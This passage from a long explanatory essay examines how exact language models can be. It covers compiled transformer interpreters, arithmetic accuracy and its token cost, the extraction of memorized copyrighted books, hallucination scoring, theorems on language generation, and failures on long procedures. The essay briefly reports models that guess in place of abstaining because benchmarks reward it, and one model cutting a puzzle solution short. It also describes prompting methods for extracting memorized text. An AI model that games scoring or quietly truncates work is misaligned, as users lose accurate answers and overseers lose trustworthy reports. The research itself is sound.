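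The grid network also illustrates the claim about the amount of computation required. It uses about 40 trillion multiplications to compute one 4,096-bit product, while an ordinary program that handles 64 bits at a time needs about 4,000.

### Attention as a memory

Another way to get an exact network is to skip training and choose the weights by hand. Theorists had already shown that transformers can simulate any computer, but their constructions typically assumed numbers of unlimited precision. *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers* (Giannou, Rajput and colleagues, 2023) presents a more practical design with at most 13 layers, whose output goes back in as its next input. The simplest machine in the paper has a single instruction: subtract the number at address A from the number at address B, store the result at B, and jump to instruction C if the result is zero or less. Any computer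 program can be rewritten as a list of such instructions. The program and its data go in the input, so the weights don't change from one program to another. *ALTA* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2025) automates part of this work with a compiler, which translates programs written in a special language into transformer weights.

Running a program requires fetching the value at one particular address, but attention normally returns a blend of values. Each earlier token has a key and a value, and the current token has a query, all of which are lists of numbers. The network scores each key by multiplying it with the query entry by entry and adding up the results. It then converts the scores into weights that add up to 1 and returns the weighted average of the values.

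To turn this into a lookup, give the entry at address j the key (2j, −j²), and request address i with the query (i, 1). The score is

2ij − j² = i² − (i − j)²,

which is highest when j = i. If the request is for address 5, the entries at addresses 4, 5 and 6 score 24, 25 and 24. With the usual conversion into shares, the right entry gets only 56 percent, which is useless as a memory. Multiplying every score by 10 raises its share to 99.99 percent. Giannou and colleagues use different keys, but they prove the same kind of result for their design: sharpening the scores brings the error as close to zero as the designer likes. If the stored values are whole numbers, rounding can then remove the error entirely. A designer can also replace the blend with a rule that returns only the top-scoring entry.

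Numerical precision still limits the number of addresses. The scores grow with the square of the address, but neighboring scores differ by only 1. The common 32-bit number format can't represent every whole number above about 17 million, so with these keys it becomes unreliable after a few thousand addresses. A 64-bit format raises the limit to tens of millions.

The most ambitious network of this kind comes from the AI company Percepta. *Can LLMs Be Computers?* (Tzamos, 2026) describes a transformer whose weights contain an interpreter for WebAssembly, a set of simple instructions that compilers can translate C programs into. To calculate 3 + 5, the network receives instructions to store 3, store 5, add them and output the result. It then executes them without calling an outside interpreter, writing a record of the execution token by token in which 3, 5 and 8 appear in turn.

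The network has seven layers and uses lookups like the one above that return only the top-scoring entry. Because each key is two numbers, software can find that entry without scoring every earlier token, and search time grows only with the logarithm of the record's length. Tzamos reports more than 30,000 tokens a second on an ordinary processor, runs of millions of steps, and a correct solution to a famously hard Sudoku in under three minutes.

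Percepta published no code with its post of 11 March 2026, but others soon tested the idea. *Yes, LLMs Can Be Computers. Now What?* (austegard.com) describes how a software architect with no background in machine learning had an AI system rebuild a small version from the description alone in a day and a half. The rebuild had 12 instructions and 964 weights, and its output matched that of a conventional interpreter token for token on every test program. *WASM Interpreter Transformer*, a larger rebuild with 258,000 weights, also runs WebAssembly instructions. By 25 March, Percepta had published a tool for compiling programs into weights. The rebuilds support the basic mechanism but do not test Percepta's reported speed on long programs.

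### What a compiled network can't do

Percepta's interpreter is flexible because it can run any program that fits, but it can't act on a loosely worded request because its weights contain nothing about language. Somebody has to write the program first, which is the burden Turing described in 1947. If the program contains a mistake, the network will carry out the mistake exactly. In these respects it works like an ordinary computer, though a slow one built from unusual parts.

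Compiled networks show that a transformer can be exact, within the limits of its numerical precision, but they don't show that a general-purpose one can. Tzamos suggests combining the two kinds of network in one model, with a general part that plans and a compiled part that executes. He says it is an open question whether large language models would still train well with such small attention heads.

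The austegard.com experiment also included training the same kind of network on examples of programs running. The trained network learned to fetch both numbers from memory and to recognize when to add them, but it didn't learn to add reliably. When it was trained on easier examples first, it got 39 of 50 program runs fully right, whereas weights that were written directly instead of learned worked at once. This was a small amateur project, but its result is consistent with Bai and colleagues' view that the obstacle lies in what training finds.

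### One task or many

Few experiments vary the number of tasks a model learns while holding everything else fixed. Kreitner and colleagues come closest. They trained a small transformer, with 117 million weights, on one task at a time and then on seven together: three kinds of comparison, addition, multiplication, division and predicting web text. They repeated this with several number formats, including their own, BitTokens, which represents a whole number or decimal as a single token made of the 64 bits that computers normally use to store it.

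The scores below are roughly the share of a number's 15 significant digits that the model gets right before its first error.

| Number format | Multiplication alone | Multiplication among seven tasks | Division alone | Division among seven tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One digit per token | 0.964 | 0.893 | 0.773 | 0.681 |
| Up to three digits per token | 0.564 | 0.450 | 0.564 | 0.522 |
| BitTokens | 0.985 | 0.991 | 0.995 | 0.989 |

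With ordinary digit tokens, broad models multiply less accurately than specialists. But every model trained on the same number of tokens, 10 billion, so the broad ones got less practice at each task, which may explain some of the gap. The number format affects accuracy far more than breadth does. With BitTokens, the broad model multiplied slightly better than the specialist.

The order of the training examples matters even more. The BitTokens model in the table learned seven tasks, starting with easy problems and moving on to harder ones. When Kreitner and colleagues dropped that ordering, its multiplication score fell from 0.991 to 0.385. The network and the range of tasks were the same, so the drop further supports the claim about training.

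Breadth did cause other problems. Kreitner and colleagues left exponents, averages and standard deviations out of the joint training because these tasks took so much of the budget that the model failed to master the others. The BitTokens model was also much worse at predicting text after joint training than after training on text alone, though it saw less text in joint training. The jointly trained model still wasn't exact, getting 97.8 percent of products fully right on numbers that the format limits to about 15 digits.

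Tseng, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *StreetMath*, report what looks like a more direct trade-off. They tried to isolate the weights that matter for exact arithmetic by removing weights from five small models, and most of the models then did as well or better at estimation. Their estimation test has 1,000 everyday questions, such as roughly how much a basket of groceries costs. Each question offers the exact answer, a good approximation and two bad ones.

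The scoring undermines this finding. Only the good approximation counts as correct, so a model that works out the exact total and chooses it gets no credit. If removing weights damages its arithmetic, the model will choose the exact answer less often, and its score can rise even if it has become no better at estimating. Before any pruning, four of the five models scored below the 25 percent expected from random guessing. One of them, Dream-7B, chose the exact answer all 1,000 times and scored zero. Tseng and colleagues also ran each setting only once.

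The study found that even slight pruning reduced accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, to almost zero, while scores on general knowledge and reading held up. The paper interprets this as a sign that exact arithmetic depends on a small, fragile group of weights. That may be true, but GSM8K requires the model to work out a number, while the other tests are multiple choice, so a badly damaged model can still guess. The study therefore gives little support to any of the three claims.

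### A calculator inside the model

If a general network has trouble learning exact arithmetic, a designer can attach a part that already does it. In *OccamLLM* (2024), Dugan and colleagues left the weights of Llama 3, a general language model, unchanged and added a module with built-in operations such as multiplication and square root. The language model's internal activity determines which operation the module performs, and the module produces the result within a single token step. The system scored 100 percent on tests of single operations. Tseng and colleagues mention a similar design by Dietz and Klakow, the Integrated Gated Calculator, which scored 98 to 99 percent.

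Adding exact arithmetic this way doesn't require giving up what Llama 3 could already do, because its weights stay the same. This counts against the claim that a general system can't also be exact, if "general system" includes the attached module. It doesn't settle whether a single trained network could do the same, because people supplied the exact part. The learned part still has to choose the operation, and if it chooses multiplication when the problem needs division, the answer will be wrong even though the module calculates correctly. The designers also have to know in advance which operations users will need.

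### The token cost of one calculation

Large models can improve their arithmetic without any new parts by writing out the working. Kreitner and colleagues measured how much working this takes. They gave eight leading models from 2025 calculations on numbers with up to 15 significant digits, 500 for each task, and told them not to use tools. GPT-5 ran at its lowest and highest reasoning settings:

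| Task | Exactly right, lowest setting | Average tokens | Exactly right, highest setting | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition and subtraction | 76.6% | 21 | 98.4% | 3,779 |
| Multiplication | 14.2% | 21 | 97.8% | 8,749 |
| Division | 6.6% | 22 | 91.4% | 16,165 |
| Exponents | 2.4% | 21 | 46.8% | 28,086 |

Kreitner and colleagues report that a single calculation usually takes 5,000 to 30,000 tokens, but some take fewer. GPT OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, got 87.2 percent of products right with an average of 1,820 tokens. Kreitner and colleagues couldn't rule out that the closed models used a hidden calculator, so they treat those models' scores as upper bounds. Newer models may need fewer tokens, but the informal 2026 check in which three of them got every product right covered at most nine digits by nine.

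GPT-5 can attempt the same range of tasks at either setting, so breadth alone can't account for the 14.2 percent. But the extra accuracy takes a lot of computation. Multiplying two 15-digit numbers by the schoolbook method takes 225 single-digit multiplications. A model that uses 30 billion weights for each token would do about 260 trillion multiplications while writing 8,749 tokens. This comparison is the strongest evidence for the claim about computation. Even at the highest setting, GPT-5 got about one product in 45 wrong.

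## Recalling facts and texts from the weights

A model can work out a sum it has never seen, but it cannot deduce a stranger's birthday or the wording of a novel. Those have to be stored in its weights.

A database stores each record under a key. A query returns the record character for character if the key exists, and a "no such record" message if it doesn't. A language model keeps no separate records. Training adjusts the same weights on every document, so a passage that appears thousands of times can leave a very precise trace, while a date that appears once may leave almost none. The model also has no built-in equivalent of the "no such record" message, and it can write "I don't know" only if training has made those words likely at that point.

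### Books in the weights

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested how much of 200 books they could extract from 14 open-weight models. The books came from Books3, a torrented collection of nearly 200,000 titles that several developers had used for training.

Cooper and colleagues gave the model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage from a book and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. They repeated this every ten characters through the whole book. They counted a passage as memorized if the probability was at least one in 1,000. Even a model that gave every correct token a probability of 90 percent would reproduce the passage only about once in 200 tries. A book's coverage is the share of its characters that fall inside at least one memorized passage.

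Text the models have not seen normally has far less than a one-in-1,000 chance of being reproduced. In a novel published after the models were trained, only the copyright notice and some popular quotations had even a one-in-a-quadrillion chance.

Llama 3.1 70B, a model from Meta with 70 billion weights, covered 96.3 percent of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and effectively all of George Orwell's *1984*. Coverage of *Harry Potter* falls as the bar rises:

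| Minimum chance of an exact 50-token continuation | Average probability per token this requires | Share of *Harry Potter* covered |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 87.1% | 96.3% |
| 1% | 91.2% | 90.9% |
| 10% | 95.5% | 75.4% |
| 50% | 98.6% | 43.3% |

If software picks each token at random according to its probability, a 98.6 percent probability for each correct token is far too low to copy a whole book. An even chance of copying 100,000 tokens without error requires about 99.9993 percent per token. But software can instead search for the most probable continuation, and then the copy is right wherever the correct words are the most probable.

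Cooper and colleagues prompted Llama 3.1 70B with "Mr. and Mrs. D", and it regenerated a whole 304-page *Harry Potter* book. The model continued from its own earlier output, with no help except a new chapter heading whenever it stopped at the end of a chapter. The result scored 0.992 on a measure of word overlap where 1 is a perfect match. Most of the differences were in spacing, capitals and italics, though the model occasionally skipped a one-line paragraph. A database would have returned those paragraphs too, so the model's recall was close to exact but not fully exact.

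Few books are stored like this. Even in Llama 3.1 70B, coverage was below 2 percent for most of the 200 books, and on average the model had memorized only about 0.6 percent of the passages in Books3. Coverage of Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim* was under 0.4 percent, although the book was in the training data.

Repetition probably explains much of the difference. The passages that models from several companies all reproduced tend to be famous quotations with many copies online. Phi 4, which Microsoft trained without whole copyrighted books, could still continue a passage from the King James Bible that one of the test books quotes. But repetition can't explain all of it. Meta trained every generation of Llama on Books3, yet the newer models typically reproduce more of a given book than older ones of the same size.

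A short prompt can also fail to bring out a text that is in the weights. Coverage of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* rose from about 12.5 percent to nearly 80 percent when Cooper and colleagues supplied 800 tokens of the book instead of 50.

Commercial assistants have also memorized text from books. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) recovered 95.8 percent of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* nearly verbatim from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8 percent from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3 percent from Grok 3 and 4.0 percent from GPT-4.1. Each result comes from a single run with settings specific to that model, so the figures don't show which model has memorized the most. The experiments covered eleven books still in copyright, and most recovered 10 percent or less.

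Claude 3.7 Sonnet could also write code and draft contracts, so flexibility doesn't prevent a network from storing a long text almost perfectly. This further supports the claim about training. Next-token prediction produces near-exact recall of a few texts and vague recall of the rest, and the developers don't choose which texts fall into each group.

### Answering when the fact isn't there

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measures recall of much more obscure material. Its test, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), has 6,000 short questions on 42 topics, including law, medicine and software. The models have no tools or reference material, and they are told to answer only if confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong.

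Another model then sorts the answers into four groups. One question asks for the heat content of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and a reply that the model isn't certain counts as an abstention. Accuracy is the share of all questions with a correct answer. The hallucination rate has a different denominator:

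hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + abstained).

The hallucination rate is the share of the questions a model failed to answer correctly on which it gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining or answering partially. It is easily misread as the share of all answers that are false. A model that gets 90 of 100 questions right and the other ten wrong has a hallucination rate of 100 percent. One that gets ten right, 45 wrong and abstains on 45 has a rate of 50 percent, though it gives far more false answers. The measure also can't distinguish blind guesses from errors that occur because the training data was wrong or the model confidently confused two similar facts.

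In October 2026 the company replaced many of the questions, so newer scores aren't comparable with those from 2025. On the new version, the rates at the models' top reasoning settings vary widely. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55 percent for GPT-6.2 Sol. Artificial Analysis' page for the test, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, gives 11 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon.

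Knowing more doesn't give a model a lower hallucination rate. GPT-6.2 Astra has the second-highest accuracy, after Claude Fable 5.2. Claude Fable 5.1 got 68 percent of the questions right, and its net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, was 46. It must therefore have got about 22 percent wrong, for a hallucination rate of nearly 70 percent. By the same arithmetic, Gemini 4 Carbon got about 59 percent right and only 5 percent wrong. Fable 5.1 recalled more, but a user who needed to rely on each answer would have been better off with Carbon.

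### Equal knowledge, different rates

In the 2025 version of the test, Grok 4 and GPT-5 both got 39 percent of the questions right, but their hallucination rates were 64 and 81 percent. *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of knowledge about people, places and other entities, reports a larger gap between two equally accurate models. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each gave descriptions that matched the facts 38.8 percent of the time. Llama was wrong on 30.0 percent of all questions and Gemma on 58.7 percent, because Llama abstained on about 31 percent and Gemma on under 3 percent.

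Such gaps arise because a model's response depends on its confidence cutoff for answering as well as on the facts it has stored. Suppose two models are given the same 100 questions. On 40 of them, both models have the right answer with high confidence. On each of the other 60, their best candidate has a 10 percent chance of being right. If one model answers only when its candidate is more likely right than wrong, it will get 40 right and abstain on 60, for a hallucination rate of zero. If the other answers everything, it will get about 46 right and 54 wrong, for a hallucination rate of 100 percent. The second model also scores higher on accuracy, although it has stored no additional facts.

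A cutoff works only if the model's confidence tracks its chance of being right. If the two were unrelated, a stricter cutoff would remove the same share of right answers as wrong ones.

Developers can apparently train a model to abstain from answering without giving it more knowledge. *Jais 3* (2026) reports on six Arabic and English models of different sizes. With extended reasoning, all six mostly abstained on factual questions they couldn't answer correctly, in both languages. Most of the other open models in the comparison, and two of the three leading commercial ones, guessed on almost every such question.

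A model that abstains too readily withholds answers it could have got right. GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half of the questions in *KGHaluBench*. An abstention can also contain errors. *PhantomBench* (2026) asked models about concepts that don't exist. In a manual check of 64 replies that correctly declined to explain them, 11 also made false or invented claims about related concepts.

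### Facts that appear once

One would expect a network trained to imitate text to give some wrong answers about obscure facts. Kalai and colleagues make this precise for arbitrary facts such as birthdays.

Take a training set with 100 million statements of people's birthdays, and suppose that 20 million of them concern people whose birthday appears nowhere else in the set. Now remove one statement at random. One time in five, it was the only statement about that person's birthday, and the remaining data gives no clue to the date. So about one in five new statements from the same source should also concern somebody whose birthday the training data never gave. (Alan Turing came up with this way of estimating what a sample has missed.)

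A calibrated model states birthdays for such people about as often as its training text would. With 365 dates to choose from and no reason to prefer one, it gets nearly all of them wrong. The bound has the form

error rate ≥ s − ε − δ,

where s is the share of statements about facts that appear exactly once, here 0.2, and δ is miscalibration, as in the earlier bound. The term ε covers lucky guesses and sampling variation, and is small when there are many statements and many possible wrong answers. The model should therefore get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong. It may well have memorized the birthdays it saw once. Their number matters because it indicates how many others it never saw.

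This explains why models should invent some kinds of fact more often than others, which was also the aim of *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. The explanation gives no reason to expect errors about things that nearly every source repeats. It also accounts poorly for one of the best-known failures, the invention of court cases. That paper describes lawyers who had to pay $5,000 for submitting research that cited such cases. Real cases usually appear in many documents, so s should be low for them.

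The bound also depends on the model being calibrated to its training text, in which people rarely write "I don't know" in place of a date. With further training, the model can learn to abstain when asked about unfamiliar names, in which case the bound no longer applies.

### What the scoring rewards

If abstention is available, why do so many models still guess? Kalai and colleagues blame the tests that developers compete on. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer, nothing for an abstention, and takes away λ points for a wrong answer. A guess with probability p of being right is worth

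p − λ(1 − p)

on average, which is positive when p is greater than λ/(1 + λ). Most tests don't subtract anything, so λ is zero and any guess is worth making. AA-Omniscience's net score sets λ to 1, so a model should answer when it is more likely right than wrong. For medical doses one might want λ = 99, which requires 99 percent confidence.

Kalai and colleagues don't think more hallucination tests will solve this. They want the dominant tests to change their scoring. One prominent ranking has partly done this. In the October 2026 version of its Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis (2026) gives AA-Omniscience accuracy a weight of 10 percent and non-hallucination a weight of 5 percent.

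Despite its two-to-one weighting toward accuracy, the combined score mostly doesn't favor guessing. If a model has 60 right answers, 20 wrong ones and 20 abstentions, and non-hallucination is one minus the hallucination rate, replacing an abstention with a guess would raise its expected score only if the guess had more than about a 78 percent chance of being right. Still, the whole component makes up only 15 percent of the index, and we don't yet know whether it will change how developers train their models.

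### Generation from examples alone

The bound on arbitrary facts comes from missing information. The limits in the theorems on language generation have a similar cause, though at first they look like a tradeoff between exactness and breadth.

In *Language Generation in the Limit*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan set up the problem as a game between an adversary and a generator. Both know a countable list of candidate languages (one that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on), each an infinite set of strings. The adversary secretly picks one language and reveals its strings one by one, in any order, so that every string eventually appears. After each string, the generator must output a new one, with no feedback on whether it belongs to the language. The generator wins if all its outputs belong to the language from some point on.

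Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that one method works for every countable list of candidate languages: given examples from one of them, it eventually generates only new, valid strings from that language. This is surprising because Gold in 1967 and Angluin in 1980 had shown that a learner given the same examples usually can't identify the language.

A small example shows how both results can be true. Suppose the candidate languages are the set of all integers and, for each integer i, the set of integers from i upwards. After the adversary reveals 5, 9 and 6, the generator can output 10, because every candidate that contains 9 also contains 10. If it always outputs a number larger than any revealed so far, it will never make a mistake, even though it can never determine whether the language has a lowest number.

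Now add a demand for breadth. At each step the generator commits to a whole set of possible outputs, and from some point on this set must contain every valid string still unrevealed and nothing invalid. The adversary can defeat any generator as follows:

1. Reveal 0, 1, 2 and so on. The language might be "0 and up", so the generator must eventually commit to exactly that.
2. When it does, reveal −1 and continue upwards until the generator commits to "−1 and up".
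3. Reveal −2, and carry on in the same way forever.

The adversary eventually revealed every integer, so the language was the set of all integers. But the generator kept returning to sets with a lowest number, which leave out infinitely many valid outputs. If it had not returned to one of those sets, it would have failed when that set was the language.

The impossibility proof in *On the Limits of Language Generation* covers a large class of generators, including those that predict the next token. *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) extended it to all generators. A generator can achieve full breadth without errors if and only if a learner could identify the language. Allowing the generator to miss a finite number of strings makes the task easier, but it remains impossible for the regular languages as a group, which are far simpler than human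 languages.

### Partial breadth

A generator can do much better if it needs to cover only part of the language. Kleinberg and Wei (2025), in *Density Measures for Language Generation*, rank a language's strings in a list and measure the fraction of the first N that the generator ever produces, as N grows. With the original method, this fraction can fall to zero. They found another method that stays valid and always covers at least a fixed positive fraction.

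Later work raised the guarantee to one half, the best possible in general. The adversary reveals one string for each one the generator outputs, so it can reveal about half of the strings before the generator outputs them. The limit therefore has little to do with ignorance of the language. *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* gives a corresponding benchmark of C/(C + 1) for a generator that produces C outputs for each example, or 90 percent with nine outputs.

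Under that paper's stricter measure, the generator has to cover a fair share of every sufficiently large region, so a good average can't make up for a large gap, such as a neglected topic. For some lists of languages, the guarantee drops to zero. When the strings are points in a space of two or more dimensions, the generator with the best guarantee for one possible language may have to do worse on another.

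This is the closest any of these theorems comes to showing that generality requires a sacrifice, because the designer has to decide which languages to favor. But the loss is in coverage, since all the generators in the comparison eventually stop making errors.

In *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026) let the generator keep making errors forever at a limited rate. For any rate above zero, they construct a collection of languages that a generator can handle at that rate but at no lower one. These collections are uncountable, but the languages that computer programs can recognize are countable, because the programs can be listed. This hierarchy of error rates therefore has no obvious counterpart in practice.

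### How the theorems bear on exactness

The games allow the generator unlimited computing power, so the theorems apply equally to a conventional program and don't reveal a weakness of neural networks. *On the Limits of Language Generation* also doesn't count miscalculations such as 1 + 1 = 3 as hallucination.

Covering one language is different from being flexible, but one could try to connect the two by treating each question paired with its correct answer as a string in a single enormous language. Breadth would then mean answering every question, and the theorems would seem to rule out doing that without errors.

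But they don't rule it out when each question has exactly one right answer, which is the case relevant to exactness. The trap for the integer generator worked because one candidate language sat entirely inside another, so no valid example could rule out the larger one. Two different complete sets of answers can't be nested like that, because they must disagree on some question, and seeing its correct answer eliminates the wrong set. The learner can therefore identify the language in the limit and, by Kalavasis and colleagues' result, have full breadth without errors. The theorem doesn't specify how many examples this takes, and that is the practical difficulty, as György and colleagues showed with the tied numbers.

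Negative examples remove the obstacle for open-ended languages as well. If every string eventually gets a label, valid or invalid, the learner can always adopt the first language on its list that fits all the labels so far. Some label will eventually contradict each wrong language listed before the true one. *On the Limits of Language Generation* suggests that human feedback after the initial training could supply such labels, though real feedback covers only a tiny share of possible outputs.

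These games require an output at every step, so a model can't abstain. Outside them, abstaining lets a model avoid false statements but leaves some questions unanswered. The model can answer those questions by retrieving the missing fact from a database or the web. It then no longer needs the fact in its weights, but it has to copy the fact from its context and can make errors in doing so.

A model that can search still has to detect when it lacks a fact. Jackson and colleagues point out that an overconfident model may skip a search it needed, and a model with little knowledge may search badly because it can't interpret the acronyms in the question. They think a model like Claude 4.5 Haiku could suit this kind of work. It got only 16 percent of the 2025 questions right, but it usually declined to answer when it lacked the fact, with a hallucination rate of 26 percent.

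## Following a long procedure without help

Looking up a fact takes one step, but many useful jobs take hundreds. Each step is so easy that a model almost never gets it wrong in isolation. The steps require no obscure knowledge and little or no hard arithmetic, but the model has to do the last one as reliably as the first.

### The Tower of Hanoi

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple started a dispute about how well language models follow long procedures without help. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), they gave models four kinds of puzzle, including the Tower of Hanoi, which has three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes on the first. The player has to move the whole stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

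The same method works for any number of disks. To move D disks, the solver moves the top D − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disk to the target peg, and then moves the other D − 1 on top of it. The number of moves, M(D), is therefore 2 × M(D − 1) + 1, which equals 2ᴰ − 1. Three disks take 7 moves, eight take 255 and ten take 1,023.

Shojaee and colleagues at Apple tested reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini on the Tower of Hanoi, with 25 attempts at each puzzle size. The models had to write out the full list of moves, and a simulator rejected any list with a wrong move. Claude solved the five-disk puzzle almost every time. Accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks and soon fell to about zero. Near that point the models also wrote fewer reasoning tokens, although they had plenty of room left. Putting the solution method in the prompt didn't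 help. The researchers concluded that these models fail to develop problem-solving abilities that generalize and are limited in exact computation.

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a comment written mostly by Claude Opus, blamed the design of the tests. In another of the puzzles, pairs of people have to cross a river under certain rules. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, but models had scored zero for failing to solve those versions.

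Lawsen pointed to the limit on output length in the Tower of Hanoi tests. At about ten tokens per move, 64,000 tokens can hold the solution for 12 or 13 disks at most. Lawsen conceded that accuracy collapsed well before that size, but argued that the models were choosing to stop. In one replication, a model broke off its list "to avoid making this too long". Lawsen also asked several models for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, which has 32,767 moves. The models' accuracy was very high, though Lawsen ran only a few trials.

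Shojaee and colleagues accepted part of this criticism. Their revised paper leaves out the unsolvable river crossings and the Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. The main result still holds, because the models already failed on much smaller puzzles. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50 of 255. A model that stopped early would leave an incomplete list, not a wrong move. The river crossing with three pairs takes only 11 moves, and Claude went wrong around the fourth.

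The success with programs suggests that the models knew the method, or had at least seen such programs in training, as Shojaee and colleagues suspect. This is compatible with the failures because carrying out the method for 255 moves is a separate ability, and exactness depends on it.

The collapse is also less sudden than it looks. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves, so if every move carried the same risk of error, it would roughly square the success rate. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2 percent of its eight-disk puzzles. Squaring that gives about 3 percent for nine disks, and at that rate 25 attempts would all fail more than 40 percent of the time.

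But a constant risk per move can't be the whole explanation. Claude got through more than 100 moves with 10 disks but failed before move 50 with 12. The shortest 12-disk solution begins with the same 1,023 moves that solve the 10-disk puzzle, so the early moves were no harder. Random selection of tokens doesn't explain the collapse either. When the software always took the top-ranked token, DeepSeek-R1 failed at eight disks, slightly earlier than it did with random selection.

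### A running sum

The Apple puzzles test both making a plan and carrying it out. Sinha and colleagues isolate the second ability by giving the model the plan. Each model receives a dictionary of common five-letter words, each assigned a whole number from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model gets one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. If "apple" is 40 and "chair" is −15, then the sequence apple, chair, apple should produce running totals of 40, 25 and 65.

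Sinha and colleagues first had Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models of several sizes answer directly, without reasoning tokens. All but the smallest model in each family got the first step right almost every time. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, was more likely than not to make a mistake within 15 turns. By the formula for long tasks, that corresponds to a per-step accuracy of about 95 percent. Larger models completed more turns before making a mistake, even though the dictionary supplied all the knowledge they needed.

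Accuracy on individual turns also fell as a run went on. Some of this decline came from the growing context. To look for other causes, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. The more errors the history contained, the more new ones the model made, an effect they call self-conditioning. They counted a turn as correct if the model updated its previous total correctly, even if that total was wrong, so the new errors weren't just old ones carried forward. Very large models such as Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were nearly perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, but they too got worse when it contained errors.

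Self-conditioning seems to be a real drawback of flexibility. Training teaches a language model to continue a text in the same manner, which lets it pick up a new task from a few examples in its context. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the same tendency makes further mistakes more likely when the model's history is full of them.

But a model can avoid this loss of exactness without becoming narrower. When Qwen3 models wrote reasoning tokens, their accuracy at turn 100 held steady even if every earlier answer was wrong. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, had weakened their tendency to continue the pattern in the context. Another is that the models worked out each turn afresh, since their reasoning didn't refer back to earlier answers. For models without reasoning, deleting old turns from the context also helped. Asking models to check their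 own totals had mixed results, partly because they made mistakes while checking.

Reasoning also lets a model take many steps in a single turn. Sinha and colleagues gave models a whole list of words at once and searched for the longest list that each could add up correctly at least 80 percent of the time. Without reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 couldn't get past six words. With reasoning, GPT-5 reached 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If errors were independent, GPT-5 would make about one mistake in 9,800 steps and Claude 4 Sonnet one in 1,900.

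Addition may be an easy test, because a model can add numbers in any order rather than step by step. Sinha and colleagues therefore repeated the test with chains of 2 × 2 matrices, whose product depends on their order. Without reasoning, the models couldn't reliably multiply even two matrices. With reasoning, they again did much better.

Self-conditioning is harder to measure in realistic work. Sinha and colleagues read failed agent runs from three benchmarks and judged that 20 to 48 percent of the failures resembled self-conditioning. They acknowledge that deciding which steps in such runs are correct is subjective.

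### Tests from 2026

The models in both studies date from 2025, and nobody seems to have published a rerun of the running-sum test on the latest ones. Models have since completed a million-move Tower of Hanoi by splitting up the work and voting on each move, but that tests the whole system, not one model working alone.

A related test uses MD5, a standard procedure that turns a message into a 128-bit fingerprint. It scrambles four 32-bit numbers over 64 rounds, and one wrong bit almost always makes the result wrong. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) had OpenAI's GPT OSS 120B carry out the procedure through 196 tool calls. The tools did the arithmetic, so the model only had to make the calls in order and copy the right numbers from one to the next.

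Of the 34 runs that produced a fingerprint, 21 were correct to the last bit. Another 71 runs never produced one, although these include some development runs that the researchers aborted. Counting all 105 runs, one in five succeeded. The most common new mistake was putting the four numbers in the wrong positions at the end of a round. The success rate fell sharply when the software removed the model's earlier reasoning from the context, even though the weights were the same.

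*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) examines what happens to a mistake after a model makes it. In this test, Qwen3-8B, a small model, kept a 400-line ledger without reasoning tokens, and each line began with a counter that went up by one. Over 20 runs, or 8,000 lines, the counter was never wrong.

Serval then changed one counter value in the model's earlier output, making it 10 too high. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number. This differs from self-conditioning because each new step was correct given the one before, but the model didn't recheck earlier values. When each later message included a reminder of the true count, the model corrected itself within two steps.

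The perfect record was also fragile. The counter failed in all 20 runs when a block of irrelevant text came before each entry, and did so again with a list of earlier entries that Serval had included to help with another part of the task. The model was probably continuing a simple pattern rather than counting entries, so its 8,000 correct lines are weak evidence of exactness.

The evidence on the strongest models of late 2026 is less direct. In *ExeWorldBench* (2026), models write code for 3D worlds in which one event has to set off the next. On one of its tasks, when run in Claude Code, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 scored about a fifth as high on 13-step chains as on short ones. GPT-6 Astra declined much less when it ran in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding tool. The models design the chain as well as implement it, so the drop may come from planning. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language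 Models on Planning Problems* (2026) reports better results for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Pro, which succeed on block-stacking puzzles similar to one of Apple's four, often using reasoning tokens as a working memory.

### Errors that add up to a threshold

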